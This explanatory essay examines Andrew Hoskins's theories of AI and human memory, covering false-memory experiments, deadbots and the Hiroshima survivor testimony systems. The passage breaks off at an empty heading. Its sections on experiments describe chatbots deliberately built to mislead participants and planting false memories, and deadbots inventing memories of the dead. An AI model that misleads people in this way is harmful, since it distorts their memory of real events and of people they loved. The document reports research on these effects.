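# Andrew Hoskins on artificial intelligence and the future of human memory

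## Who Andrew Hoskins is and how he understands memory

Andrew Hoskins is a scholar of media and memory who holds the Chair in AI, Memory and War at the University of Edinburgh. He works in memory studies, where researchers from several disciplines examine how individuals and societies remember and forget. In recent years he has turned to generative AI systems, which produce new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. *AI and memory* (Hoskins, 2024) argued that these systems change "what memory is and what memory does" and push memory beyond human influence and control. Much of the vocabulary in that argument is older than ChatGPT, in one case by more than twenty years.

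Hoskins was Professor of Global Security at the University of Glasgow before he moved to Edinburgh in January 2025. In a post about his last lecture at Glasgow, he said he had been at the university for thirteen years. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Andrew Hoskins* page, his research on war now centres on how people take part in wars through digital media, the subject of a project that runs from September 2025 to August 2030.

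He has probably influenced memory studies as much by editing as by writing. He founded the journal *Memory Studies* with the cognitive psychologist Amanda Barnier, the historian Wulf Kansteiner and the philosopher John Sutton. It did not quite do what its founders wanted. Hoskins and Barnier admit in the editorial *Meeting at the crossroads of memory mind media* that it mostly publishes work on social and cultural remembering, which they call memory "in the wild", while psychologists who study memory "in the head" tend to publish elsewhere. The editorial appeared in *Memory, Mind & Media*, a journal meant to bring the two groups together. Hoskins edits it with the developmental psychologist Qi Wang, according to Cambridge University Press' *Editors-in-Chief* page. He and Sutton also founded a Palgrave Macmillan book series on memory. NSI's *Matthew Ford and Andrew Hoskins Biographies* (2022)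 also lists *Digital War* among the journals he founded.

### Memory in the head and memory in groups

Psychologists commonly divide memory into three stages: encoding, when a person takes in an experience; storage, when they keep it; and retrieval, when they recall it later. A hint can help when retrieval fails, but not when encoding does. For example, the first letter of a name may help someone recall what a neighbour's sister is called, but no hint will help them recall the colour of a stranger's coat they never looked at. Hoskins relied on this distinction in 2024 because his first claim about AI concerns encoding.

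Few researchers now think of memory as a storehouse, though the three stages can suggest one. In work reported in *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story after longer and longer intervals. They shortened it, dropped what made no sense to them and replaced strange things with familiar ones, turning canoes into boats, for example. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild the past when they recall it. Hoskins accepts this view, and says that the situation in which people recall past events influences how they remake them.

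This is also partly why he treats chatbots as a subject for memory studies. A user types a prompt, and the system produces something in the present from what people wrote, said and recorded in the past. To Hoskins, that sounds much like the accepted definition of human memory. The likeness is limited, though, because Bartlett's readers had actually read the story they distorted.

Hoskins shifts attention from the person recalling, whom Bartlett studied, to the media around that person. He uses the term "memory ecology" for the idea that remembering and forgetting are bound up with the technologies and media of a given time and place. Researchers disagree about how deep this influence goes. The psychologist Linda Henkel reported in 2014 that people who photographed objects in a museum remembered those objects less well, which is an effect on specific memories. Daniel Schacter, a psychologist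 known for his work on memory errors, told Hoskins in a 2021 interview that there was no evidence of anything broader, such as heavy social media use changing the experience of memory across many areas of life, though he thought it might eventually happen. Hoskins replies in the 2024 article that generative AI "surely" marks such a change, but he offers no experiment to support this. His evidence concerns what machines can now produce, which does not by itself show a change in how people remember. The modest version of his view, that media shape what people recall and how, is much easier to defend.

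The other half of his background is sociological. The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs introduced the concept of collective memory in the 1920s and 1930s. The article *Collective memories and social roles*, on the Paris attacks of November 2015, traces the concept to Halbwachs's intuition that "we never remember alone". Halbwachs used the example of musicians, who each have their own memories of a piece but can form them only because of a social system outside any one of them. He called such supports the social frameworks of memory. Later writers have used "collective memory" more loosely, for anything from commemorations to national myths. Here it means what a group holds in common about its past.

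Halbwachs also thought that this common past is limited. "Our hold on the past", he wrote, "never exceeds a certain boundary", and the boundary moves as a group enters a new phase of its existence, as if the group had to shed old events to make room for new ones. Many scholars connect this boundary with living memory, the past as remembered by people still alive who experienced it. On that reading, living memory of an event ends when the last witnesses die, however many books and films remain. Hoskins's main example is the hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose average age is now over 85.

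### The concepts he brought to AI

The oldest of Hoskins's own terms is "new memory", which he used in the title of a 2001 article. The term means that remembering always takes shape in the present, through the technologies, media and institutions of the day and under the influence of whoever controls them. As these change, so does the value people place on remembering and forgetting. For example, someone who watched the attacks of 11 September 2001 on television may have seen the same footage on many anniversaries since. Broadcasters chose those pictures and keep choosing them, so they have partly shaped that person's memory of the day. The word "new" is a little misleading, because by this definition memory has been new in every period that had media of any kind. Hoskins wants to track how this mix of influences changes from one period to the next.

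In 2013 Hoskins used the term "decay time" for the rate at which the past fades along with the media that carry it. Newsprint yellows, videotape loses its picture, and letters go missing in a house move. People could more or less tell how long such things would last. Digital media are harder to predict, because a recipient may have copied a message and passed it on before the sender deletes it. Hoskins sees some value in the old decay, since it helped societies smooth over what earlier generations had done. He calls the digital past "more unpredictable and stickier", but he is not committed to saying that digital records last for ever, and he also mentions the opposite fear, that obsolete software and hardware will leave much of it unreadable. The two worries are compatible if his main point is that nobody can tell any longer what will survive, but they are harder to reconcile with his stronger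 statements about the end of forgetting.

Around 2011 he began writing about "connective memory", which arises from the continual links among people, devices and networks rather than being stored in any one mind or archive. He applied the idea to the London bombings of 7 July 2005. A more everyday example would be a phone that displays a photograph from the same date six years ago. The owner sends it to a friend, who says it was a different beach, and a third person supplies another picture from that afternoon, though none of them had been trying to remember anything. In the 2024 article, Hoskins suggests that connective memory has "perhaps" given way to "sharded" memory, in which millions of separate chatbot conversations split the past into personal versions.

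The boldest of the earlier ideas is the "memory of the multitude", from a 2018 chapter subtitled "the end of collective memory". Mandolessi (2023), in *The digital turn in memory studies*, treats it as a radical form of the common view that digital media have altered collective memory. Roughly, Hoskins argues that in the broadcast era the collective was in effect an audience, held together by consuming the same representation, typically a big televised event. Shared viewing made memory uniform and stable. With digital media, people post, edit and comment instead of only watching, and the result keeps changing. Hoskins concludes that collective memory ends with the broadcast era, because collective memory and broadcasting depended on each other. Hashtag commemoration, which *Collective memory and social media* (2025) lists among the new practices that social media have made possible, is a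 good example of what he thinks has replaced it. Thousands of people mark the same event under one label without all having seen the same programme.

The conclusion seems too strong. It follows only if collective memory needs a mass audience, and Halbwachs's musicians did not need one. Broadcasting supported a particular kind of collective memory, national in scale and fairly uniform, and this is the kind that has weakened. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes the present state of collective memory as "kaleidoscopically fragmented", which agrees with much of what Hoskins says. But it also suggests that the internet has in some ways revived older patterns, and cites work on the parallels between online communication and oral tradition. Hoskins himself has continued to use the term. In 2024 he wrote of AI "remixing" individual and collective memory, which suggests that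 he does not think collective memory has ended.

The last concept is the "shadow archive", which Hoskins dates to 2009. It is the record of messages, photographs, searches, locations and likes that billions of people leave behind by living digitally. Hardly anyone made these things to help them remember, and for years nobody could do much with the archive as a whole. Hoskins argues that generative AI finally makes it "accessible, meaningful, and usable". One of his examples is Google's privacy policy, which lets the company train its models on publicly available online information.

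The term covers both text that companies collect from public websites and people's private messages and photographs. Public text can shape a model's output without giving anyone access to a particular person's life, because training extracts patterns across all the text and mostly does not keep separate records. Private messages and photographs can give a detailed picture of one person, but usually only to a service that holds them or is given them. Hoskins's more alarming cases tend to involve private material, while his statements about scale are based on public text.

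These concepts predate the technology he now writes about. Hoskins first used his name for the whole condition, the "third way of memory", in a public lecture called "The Algorithmic Past" in Glasgow on 26 March 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This counts somewhat in his favour, since he was looking for a mixture of human and machine remembering before chatbots made it obvious. But because the phrase is older than ChatGPT, it does not identify what is new about generative AI. For that he needs his more specific claims of 2024.

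### His writing on AI

"AI and memory" appeared online on 11 September 2024 in *Memory, Mind & Media*. Because Hoskins was one of the journal's editors, Barnier managed the peer review, with three anonymous reviewers. The article opened a special collection that Hoskins edits with Anthony Downey, who works on visual culture, and the media scholar Amanda Lagerkvist. The editors describe the article as "agenda setting" in their call for papers, Memory, Mind & Media's *AI and Memory Special Collection* (2025). The topics they invite include "the conversational past", deadbots and data decay, all of which appear in the article. Hoskins reported that they had commissioned twenty papers before the call closed at the end of January 2025. A good part of the scholarly response to his ideas has therefore come out in a collection that he helped to plan. As a result, many of the responses start from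 his terms, though they are not necessarily friendly.

Later in 2025, the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, published an article Hoskins wrote with Luli van der Does of Hiroshima University's Center for Peace. In *Fall of Living Memory*, van der Does and Hoskins ask what could replace human testimony once the generation that survived the atomic bombings has gone, and they see both great potential and great risk in using AI to do so. "AI & collective memory", a six-page review article in *Current Opinion in Psychology*, followed in February 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's listing.

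Publishers announced two books for 2026. The first, *Memorybot* (Hoskins, 2026), is a short book from Polity with chapters on the memorial self, anonymity, forgetting and what he calls the radicalisation of memory. According to the booksellers' description, Hoskins argues that a new social order is emerging in which "hybrid memory" is increasingly dominant, anonymity is declining and human forgetting has effectively ended. In another version of the description, he makes the stronger claim that AI makes human forgetting impossible. One retailer listed the hardback for publication on 10 September 2026. The subtitle is "AI and the End of Human Memory", but an earlier notice, RUSI's *Andrew Hoskins*, had "the End of the Human Past".

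Hoskins wrote the second book, *The AI Memory Machine*, with Kristina Cimova, whose doctoral research dealt with corruption and collective memory in Central Europe, and Danny Pilkington, a sociologist at Glasgow. Oxford University Press scheduled it for about 8 October 2026. Going by the publisher's description, Hoskins, Cimova and Pilkington (2026) draw on interviews with people in the memory technology industry and give more room to economics than Hoskins does in the 2024 article. They treat the individual's past as a commodity that companies mine and sell, and ask who controls the machinery.

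The 2024 article is still the fullest statement of the position and makes three claims. AI detaches the human past from the present by generating a past that never existed, which no one experienced or encoded as memory. It also makes the past conversational by letting people talk with versions of their earlier selves and of the dead. Finally, it creates a third way of memory, a mixture of human and machine remembering that both helps and endangers people's capacity to remember and forget deliberately.

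## The claim that AI makes a past that never existed

Hoskins's first claim about AI depends on the distinction between encoding, storage and retrieval. He develops it over several pages of the 2024 article and never sets it out as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People can remember an event only if somebody encoded it.
2. Generative AI produces its output from patterns in data and does not retrieve it from anyone's experience.
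3. People nevertheless meet this output as the past.
4. So AI detaches the human past from the present.

The first premise is ordinary psychology. The second is true of an image model, or of a chatbot that answers from its training alone, but not of everything Hoskins discusses. One of his examples is Personal.AI, whose founder he interviewed and which keeps a customer's data in "memory blocks", each tied to a time, certain people, a context and an emotion. If such a service finds what the customer wrote to their sister last March, it has retrieved a record, as someone might by looking in a diary.

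The third premise is about what people do, so it needs evidence of their behaviour. Even with that evidence, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone can read historical novels for years without becoming detached from their own childhood. To detach people from their past, generated material would have to displace their memories, alter them or mix with them. Hoskins does think this happens. He describes AI's version of the past as uncanny, familiar yet unreal, and says that we can no longer believe our own eyes when we see it.

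### What "never existed" covers

Hoskins explains the phrase as a past "never encoded into memory (never experienced) in the first place". But failing to encode something is different from not experiencing it, and neither is the same as the event never having happened. Someone can live through a whole evening and encode very little of it.

Suppose a woman remembers her childhood kitchen, which nobody photographed, and an image model draws it from her description. The picture is new, but the kitchen existed and she encoded it.

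Suppose a couple give an AI system their old phone locations and card payments, and it works out that they once sat in the same café, without noticing each other, two years before they met. This fits Hoskins's definition well, since he says that AI can extract a past nobody noticed or encoded. But the afternoon in the café did happen, even though no memory of it existed. Detectives and archaeologists have long pieced together events that no witness noticed. AI makes this work easy enough to do on anyone's private life. It can also make mistakes, and if one phone's location was off by a street, the couple now have a story about something that never happened.

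"Never existed" is literally true of a faked video of a politician's speech, because there was no speech and no audience. Hoskins also describes "a future that never will exist", which includes AI-generated photographs of weddings and birthdays for people with incurable illnesses who are unlikely to live to see them. Those pictures are invented too, but presumably nobody in the family mistakes them for records of real events.

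Hoskins uses the phrase "a past that never existed" for all of these cases. His alarm makes most sense for the faked speech, his definition best fits the café, and his most hopeful example is like the kitchen. "A past that nobody encoded" would be more accurate, but it still wouldn't cover the kitchen case.

### Carmen's balcony

The hopeful example is Synthetic Memories, a project that the Barcelona design studio Domestic Data Streamers has run since 2022. The studio works with displaced people and immigrants who lost family photographs when they moved, or who want a picture of something nobody photographed. A person describes the scene in an interview. An engineer turns the description into a written prompt for an image model, which generates a picture.

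When Carmen was 94, she told Pau Garcia, the studio's director, that her father had been a prisoner in la Modelo, a Barcelona jail that held political prisoners, when she was six. He had been a doctor for the anti-fascist front. Her mother would pay a family who lived opposite the jail to let her and Carmen onto their balcony, where he could see them from his window. They had no other way of seeing each other. From Carmen's account, the studio produced an image that looked like an old photograph of a mother and daughter on a balcony. Hoskins reports that Carmen only really recognised the scene when she saw a blurred version.

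The studio prefers blurred images. It used DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, image models from 2022 that could produce misshapen faces and half-formed bodies. Garcia finds these distortions helpful because he thinks memories also look a little different each time someone returns to them. He told Hoskins that clarity and realism mattered less than "emotional truth". A blurred picture also leaves room for the mother's face as Carmen remembers it, whereas a sharp one has to show a particular face, which the model has to make up if Carmen never described it.

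Hoskins calls such pictures "glitch memories". He contrasts them with flashbulb memories, which psychologists define as memories so vivid that they seem photographic, such as a memory of hearing about an assassination. Carmen's picture is his main example of the good side of the third way of memory. The model generated an image that Carmen could not have made, and she decided whether it was right. Hoskins hopes this could help people whose past is faded, traumatic or undocumented.

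He goes further and says that the technique overcomes forgetting, which is harder to accept. Carmen told the story before the picture existed, so she had not forgotten the balcony. The picture may have made the memory more vivid or easier to share with her family, which is valuable. But evidence that it brought back something lost would require her to have added new details after seeing it, and somebody to have checked them.

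Her recognition doesn't confirm the details of the story either, because the blurred picture would look right even if some of them were wrong. A woman who was 94 in 2023 was six in about 1935, but Franco's troops did not take Barcelona until January 1939, when she would have been nine or ten. Perhaps she was older than she remembered, or someone who retold the story got the period wrong.

The example is hopeful mostly because Carmen was in charge. She had the memory first, chose to share it with the studio, and could reject the result, whereas a politician in a faked video has none of these advantages.

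### Whether this is new

Bartlett found that people rebuild the past whenever they recall it, so a machine that builds a version of the past may seem to be doing nothing new. Hoskins can't easily dismiss this objection, because he uses the same similarity between people and machines to bring chatbots into memory studies. He replies that AI memories are "generated rather than retrieved". Bartlett's readers distorted a story they had read, whereas someone who fakes a speech has no original speech to distort.

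That reply works well for the faked speech but less well for a chatbot's answer about the Normandy landings. The chatbot's answer draws, through many intermediate sources, on what people who landed there said and wrote, so it is closer to hearsay than to invention. But a chatbot can also add invented details in the same tone.

People have also always learned about pasts they did not live through. A child hears about a war from her grandmother, reads about it at school and watches it in films. Hoskins answers that today's conflict over the past is "fundamentally different", because generative AI mostly does not represent a past that people once lived and shared. This is overstated, since much AI output summarises records of real events.

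Still, he is right that something has changed. A grandmother who gets a date wrong has misremembered it, and a propagandist who lies means to deceive. But a model can produce a false account of a massacre without anyone having remembered, believed or intended it. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh describes what he and his colleague Elizaveta Kuznetsova call "routine Holocaust distortion". A chatbot can misrepresent the Holocaust in reply to an ordinary question, for instance because it hallucinates, presenting invented things as fact. This is arguably a better example of a past that never existed than a deepfake is, because nobody has to set out to fake anything.

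Schacter doubted that media had changed memory in general. Hoskins's reply is that generative AI is a step change, and the timing at least supports him, since ChatGPT came out the year after their interview. The experiments that psychologists and computer scientists have run since then test narrower effects, of a kind Schacter already accepted. He had reviewed research on how technology affects four of the seven "sins" of memory, his name for common kinds of memory error. Two of the seven are suggestibility, when a person takes on a false detail from outside, and misattribution, when they remember something but are wrong about where it came from.

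### Experiments on AI and false memories

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a wrong detail in an AI summary changes what people remember seeing. The researchers, from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, showed participants a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign for some participants and a yield sign for others. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered twelve two-choice questions about the video.

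SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports results for the 328 people in the final analysis. Of those who had read about the right sign, 83.6% identified it correctly, compared with only 44.8% of those who had read about the wrong sign, which is slightly worse than a coin toss. Overall, 96.6% of participants knew whether the scene took place by day or by night, so they had not forgotten the video as a whole.

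The gap of about 39 points, between 84% and 45%, shows roughly how many answers depended on which summary a person had read. It doesn't show how much accurate memory was lost, because both groups read a summary, and some people in the higher-scoring group may have learned the right sign from it. Some of the people who were misled presumably remembered the sign until they read the summary. Others may never have noticed it and simply believed what they read, which is sensible. Psychologists have argued about how to tell these cases apart since the 1980s. The difference matters for Hoskins because people who never noticed the sign had no memory of it for the summary to alter.

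The researchers also planted the wrong signs themselves, by editing AI-written summaries. In a separate part of the study, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for twenty summaries of the animations, and nineteen didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The result is startling, but it comes from one prompt, two very similar clips and two models, neither of which was the strongest available by then. The memory test was about a wrong detail, so it doesn't show how leaving out the collision would affect a witness's memory.

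The effect is much older than AI. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published experiments with 1,242 participants in which they swapped stop signs and yield signs. They found that misleading information did more damage just before the test than straight after the event, and the 2026 participants also read the summary shortly before their test. Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some of them that a person had written the summary and others that an AI had. This made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Labelling a summary as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect anyone, but the result also gives no sign that AI has a special power over memory. Sim's description of AI as "a new method of delivering misinformation" seems about right.

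Pictures can have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic human memories*, showed photographs to 200 people, gave them an unrelated task and then divided them into four groups of fifty. One group saw the originals again. The others saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. This last group had 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and was 1.19 times as confident in them. The 24 photographs showed weddings, city streets and races, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report. Some of the edits changed people's expressions, and others added soldiers or signs of climate change.

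People in this experiment came to remember things that were never in the original scene, which is close to what Hoskins has in mind. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab considers this very different from fooling people with deepfakes, according to the lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. Someone fooled by a faked speech has a false belief about a politician, while someone who looks through altered holiday photographs may remember a guest who was never there.

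The researchers also suggest that therapists might use the effect to help people reframe their memories. That would be closer to Carmen's case, and it raises the awkward possibility that her picture changed what she remembers. We can't tell from the experiment whether it did, because the experiment used sharp pictures of other people's lives. Carmen's was a blurred picture of her own life, made from her account of it.

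Conversation may have a stronger effect on false memories than text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article. Some read nothing further, some read an honest or misleading summary, and others discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect on false memories. People who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who read nothing further, but this difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) simulated interviews with crime witnesses to compare a generative chatbot with a scripted one, a survey and a control group, and reached a similar conclusion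 about chatbots.

The weak result for summaries may be compatible with the 2026 experiment, although the two appear to conflict. If the five groups in the study with the weak result were equal in size, each had only 36 people, few enough to miss a moderate effect. Sim, Eiger and Kohno had far more people in each group and asked directly about the one detail they had changed.

All of these experiments concern particular memories, such as a road sign or a face in a photograph, so they give Schacter no reason to change his mind about memory in general. To look for a general effect, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users of AI for years and test them on events that no AI system had described to them. If the heavy users became worse at telling what they had seen from what they had read, that would be the kind of broad change he was asking about.

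The experiments also suggest a different mechanism from the one Hoskins describes. He says that AI breaks the relationship between encoding, storage and retrieval. But the people who read about the wrong sign seem to have encoded it in the usual way, stored it for a few minutes and retrieved it in the test. At least some of them had probably lost track of where it came from, which is misattribution in Schacter's sense. A more modest conclusion, and probably a better one, is that AI greatly increases the supply of material that people can take in and later mistake for something they saw or reliably learned.

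### How many people ask chatbots about the past

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people recalled more facts from AI-generated summaries of historical events than from human-written ones. This is a benefit when the summary is accurate, but a text that is easier to remember may also make its mistakes easier to remember.

The third premise, that people meet AI output as the past, has some support from a survey that Makhortykh ran in 2025 with Victoria Vziatysheva, who studies how people interact with AI. Of the 1,000 people surveyed in the United States, 18.6% reported using generative AI chatbots to get information about the Holocaust, as did 12.7% of the 1,000 surveyed in Germany. The American figure is high for a single historical subject, and the share who have asked a chatbot about any part of the past is probably higher. The figures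 don't show how often people asked or whether they believed the answers.

Makhortykh also points out that search engines lead people to outside sources, while chatbots answer directly. The answer may include links, but users don't need to open them. Someone who learns about a concentration camp this way may remember what they learned years later but have no book, museum or witness to connect it with.

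## Talking with the dead and with recorded survivors

Hoskins uses the term "conversational past" for a past that people encounter by talking with a chatbot or avatar, as when someone asks a chatbot about a concentration camp. But he is more interested in conversations with particular people, either the dead or the user's own earlier self. MindOS, for example, advertised a "Memory Twin" that would let customers look back on any moment of their lives by asking an AI companion about it.

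His argument starts from an idea that many memory researchers accept, that people form memories partly by talking about them. When two sisters discuss an old holiday, each corrects the other, and both may remember it differently afterwards. Hoskins thinks AI companies have taken over this ideal by promising an "eternal conversation with the past you, and the past others". But after one sister dies, a system that speaks in her name can go on producing replies that she can no longer dispute, and whoever runs it can influence how her family remembers her.

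The dead could never object to biographies or family stories either, so the argument depends on replies in the person's own voice being different. They are different, because a cloned voice makes anyone's sentence sound like the dead woman's, while readers of a biography know that the opinions in it are the biographer's.

### Deadbots and consent

A deadbot is an AI system designed to imitate a person after their death. Other writers call it a deathbot or griefbot. Hoskins distinguishes two forms. A living person trains a prospective deadbot for others to use later. Customers of HereAfter AI, for instance, answer a virtual interviewer's questions and upload pictures so that their relatives can one day ask for their stories. Other people build a retrospective deadbot after the person dies, using whatever recordings, messages and photographs they can find.

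The difference matters mainly for consent. HereAfter's customers have agreed to take part and chosen what to tell, whereas the subject of a retrospective deadbot has usually done neither. But even HereAfter's customers can't foresee every later use. A company could go bankrupt and sell its recordings, or use stories that people recorded for playback to train a system that makes up new ones.

Hoskins distinguishes both forms from deepfakes, a term that usually means fabricated video or sound that people can't talk to, made to mislead or entertain. He doesn't apply this distinction very strictly in his own examples.

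Madeline de Figueiredo lost her husband, Eli, in her twenties. Nearly two years later, she used AI to clone his voice from digital recordings to have one last "impossible conversation" with him. She wrote that hearing him speak new words was worse than reality in some ways and better in others. She wanted to stay for ever and also to "immediately eject myself from the self-deception". Hoskins mentions no consent from Eli. The case is still more benign than most retrospective ones, because his widow made the clone for herself and could stop using it when she liked. However, the company whose software she used presumably received the recordings too.

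The other cases are public and political. In 2024, parents of children killed in American shootings cloned the children's voices for automated calls to lawmakers in a campaign for stricter gun control. Consent came from the parents because the children could not give it. Hoskins calls this a new kind of "memory activism" and classes the calls as retrospective deadbots. But the calls played recorded messages that couldn't answer questions, so they were closer to deepfakes by Hoskins's own definition.

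One of the voices belonged to Joaquin Oliver, who was seventeen when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. In 2020, his parents released a deepfake video that showed him urging people to vote. In August 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of him that his parents had commissioned. This is presumably the interview with a murdered teenager that opens the publisher's description of *Memorybot*. When Acosta asked for a solution to gun violence, the avatar recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement.

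The avatar in the interview was the only one of the three imitations that could hold a conversation. People wrote the words in the earlier video and calls and could take responsibility for them, but a model composed the avatar's answers, so perhaps nobody had decided that Joaquin would have said this. The same answer might appear in any campaign leaflet, and viewers learned nothing about him from it. His parents knew him far better than any critic did and may well be right that he would have joined their campaign, but they still had to guess what a boy who died at seventeen would think at twenty-five.

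### Whether mourners are deceived

Mair, Saha and colleagues are much less worried in *'Digital necromancy'*. They are sociologists who study remembrance and have themselves experimented with AI versions of the dead. They argue that the technology extends what mourners already do. People have long kept portraits, photographs and relics, and they often imagine what a dead parent would have told them in a crisis. Nobody confuses a photograph with the person in it, and Mair and colleagues expect people to treat an AI version the same way, as an aid to remembering. They call general worries about it "wildly overblown".

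They seem right that few users believe they are talking to the dead. De Figueiredo herself used the word "self-deception", and Joaquin's father, Manuel Oliver, told Acosta that he knew this was AI and was not trying to bring his son back. But people can know what a system is and still pick up false details from it, as participants in the road-sign experiment did even though they knew an AI had written the summary. A widow who never forgets that she is using software might still remember, years later, that her husband liked a song he never heard. This is a guess, since those participants were remembering an animated accident and not someone they had loved.

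The comparison with photographs is also weaker once the system replies. When a woman imagines her late mother's advice, she draws on her own knowledge of her mother and knows that the words are her own. With a generative deadbot, a model produces the words, and its information about her mother may come from a few hundred text messages.

Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, tried four such services on themselves, spending about two days on each. They recorded twenty memories each for HereAfter and Almaya. They gave Séance AI their own WhatsApp messages and emails, and gave You, Only Virtual the same texts plus long voice notes. They did not recruit other people, to avoid harming anyone who might be grieving.

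HereAfter and Almaya used AI to organise and find what the customer had recorded, while Séance AI and You, Only Virtual generated new replies. This distinction is separate from the one between Hoskins's two forms. The researchers prepared their You, Only Virtual avatars while alive and with full consent, which made the avatars prospective deadbots, yet the avatars said things that neither researcher had ever said. Knowing that a deadbot is prospective therefore tells a family something about consent, but whether the person actually said its words depends on whether it retrieves recordings or generates replies.

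The two generative services performed badly. One researcher described herself to You, Only Virtual as funny, kind, energetic and driven, and the avatar kept repeating the description. Séance AI discussed a death by drowning in an upbeat tone, with too many emojis. It wrote formally when it had emails to imitate and in short, excited sentences when it had WhatsApp messages, but it couldn't switch between the two as a person would. One cloned voice sounded "too posh" to its intended listener. Very occasionally a system produced the perfect story or tone, and sometimes one invented a memory. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy call the conversations with these two services "wholly insincere and uncanny", though they also found the memories in the other two services too flat and tame.

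The two researchers acknowledge that mourners may react very differently from sceptics talking to imitations of themselves. They tested the services in autumn 2024, when Séance AI ran on GPT-4. Newer models would probably be much less clumsy, but they may not solve the problem of invented memories, because a false story is harder to notice when it is told well.

They also noticed that when they recorded stories for HereAfter and Almaya, they changed their tone to suit the relatives they imagined listening. People who write memoirs do this too, and users of later software probably will as well. So even a deadbot made with full consent and no invented words preserves people partly as they wished to appear.

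There is little evidence from people who are grieving. In 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of which imitated the person who had died. Most of what the mourners said about the chatbots was positive. They had chosen to try a chatbot and could say what they liked about it, but not whether they would have grieved better or worse without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar mourners with and without deadbots for a year or more, including those who tried one and stopped.

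### Yoshiko Kajimoto's recorded answers

Hoskins's most detailed case of the conversational past involves a living woman and does not use generative AI. Yoshiko Kajimoto was fourteen and 2.3 kilometres from the hypocentre when the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. She has spoken publicly about it since 2001. In spring 2022, when she was 91, the Japanese broadcaster NHK filmed her from morning to evening for five days as she answered more than 900 questions.

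Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Passing Down the Memories of That Day to Countless Generations to Come* describes how NHK built the system. NHK staff collected questions from young people in Hiroshima, including high school students who had read Kajimoto's memoir. Seiko Ikuta, the chief producer, had come across an American device that preserves the testimony of Holocaust survivors. She thought people could learn most by asking a survivor their own questions, and that they might not find time for long recordings.

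Visitors sit in front of a life-size image of Kajimoto. The AI uses keywords in a question to find an answer among the recordings. If someone asks what she first ate after the bombing, for example, the keywords "atomic bomb" and "food" lead to her account of crying over a rice ball. Visitors could in principle ask anything, but the system sometimes mishears them, so NHK prepared a list of 99 questions to choose from. Some have nothing to do with the war, such as whether she was ever in love.

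A reporter for The Japan Times (2023) tried the system during the G7 summit in Hiroshima and asked how people overseas had reacted to Kajimoto's story. The answer began at once. Kajimoto said a professor in France had told her that nuclear weapons were necessary for deterrence, which disappointed her very much. A different audience gave her a standing ovation the next day, and she concluded that it was better to build momentum among ordinary people than among those higher up.

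Kajimoto said all of this herself. A generative avatar trained on the same recordings could also answer questions that nobody asked her in 2022, such as questions about a war that began in 2030. It would attribute an opinion on that war to her even if she had died before it started.

NHK's system can also mislead by playing the wrong clip. Suppose a visitor asked whether Kajimoto had forgiven the bomber's crew and heard her answer to a question about forgiving a relative. Her own words would then give a false impression of her. But someone could compare the clip with the original question and correct the match, whereas a generated answer has no original to compare it with. The Kajimoto case therefore gives people a conversational past without inventing a past that never existed, so one of Hoskins's first two claims about AI can hold without the other.

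Hoskins and van der Does interviewed Kajimoto in March 2024. She told them that it had been hard to win her family's approval. Her relatives worried about her welfare, and about who might use the recordings in future and how. Hoskins reports that NHK appears to own the device and that Kajimoto has no specific ownership of the recorded content. His source is the interview, not a contract, so the legal position may be more complicated. The family's worry was reasonable, because five days of professional video of one woman answering 900 questions would be excellent material for a generative imitation, and the family has to trust whoever holds the files not to make one.

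In the 2024 article, Hoskins wrote that Japan had to decide whether to "take the leap" to generative AI, and that fear of the risks was causing "stasis" in the institutions that preserve survivors' memory. Hiroshima's city government was already moving ahead, but with a system like NHK's. In June 2024, *Hiroshima City to permanently install devices for simulated dialogue with A-bomb survivors* (Nobira, 2024) reported that the city planned five devices for its peace museum, memorial hall and schools. The city's basic specification, *被爆証言応答装置製作等業務基本仕様書*, requires them to be at least equal to NHK's and to use the testimony of five more survivors.

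The city also wants visitors to know something about a survivor before they ask questions. According to the City of Hiroshima's answers to bidders (*質疑応答書*), visitors are to watch a testimony film of fifteen or thirty minutes first. This should make it easier to notice when a clip doesn't fit the question.

The city filmed one of the five, Sadao Yamamoto, in November 2024, when he was 93, and thirteen schoolchildren asked some of the questions. *Hiroshima City films A-bomb testimony to develop AI system for simulated dialogue* (Shimotaka, 2024) reported that he called the device significant because it gave survivors a way to leave their testimony. The city hoped to have the devices in use by August 2025. A year later it was still preparing for full operation, with trial sessions for thirty people at a time at a museum in Kitakyushu. In its announcement, the City of Kitakyushu told journalists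 that the AI does not generate answers on a survivor's behalf or synthesise video or voices.

### Replacing testimony and protecting it

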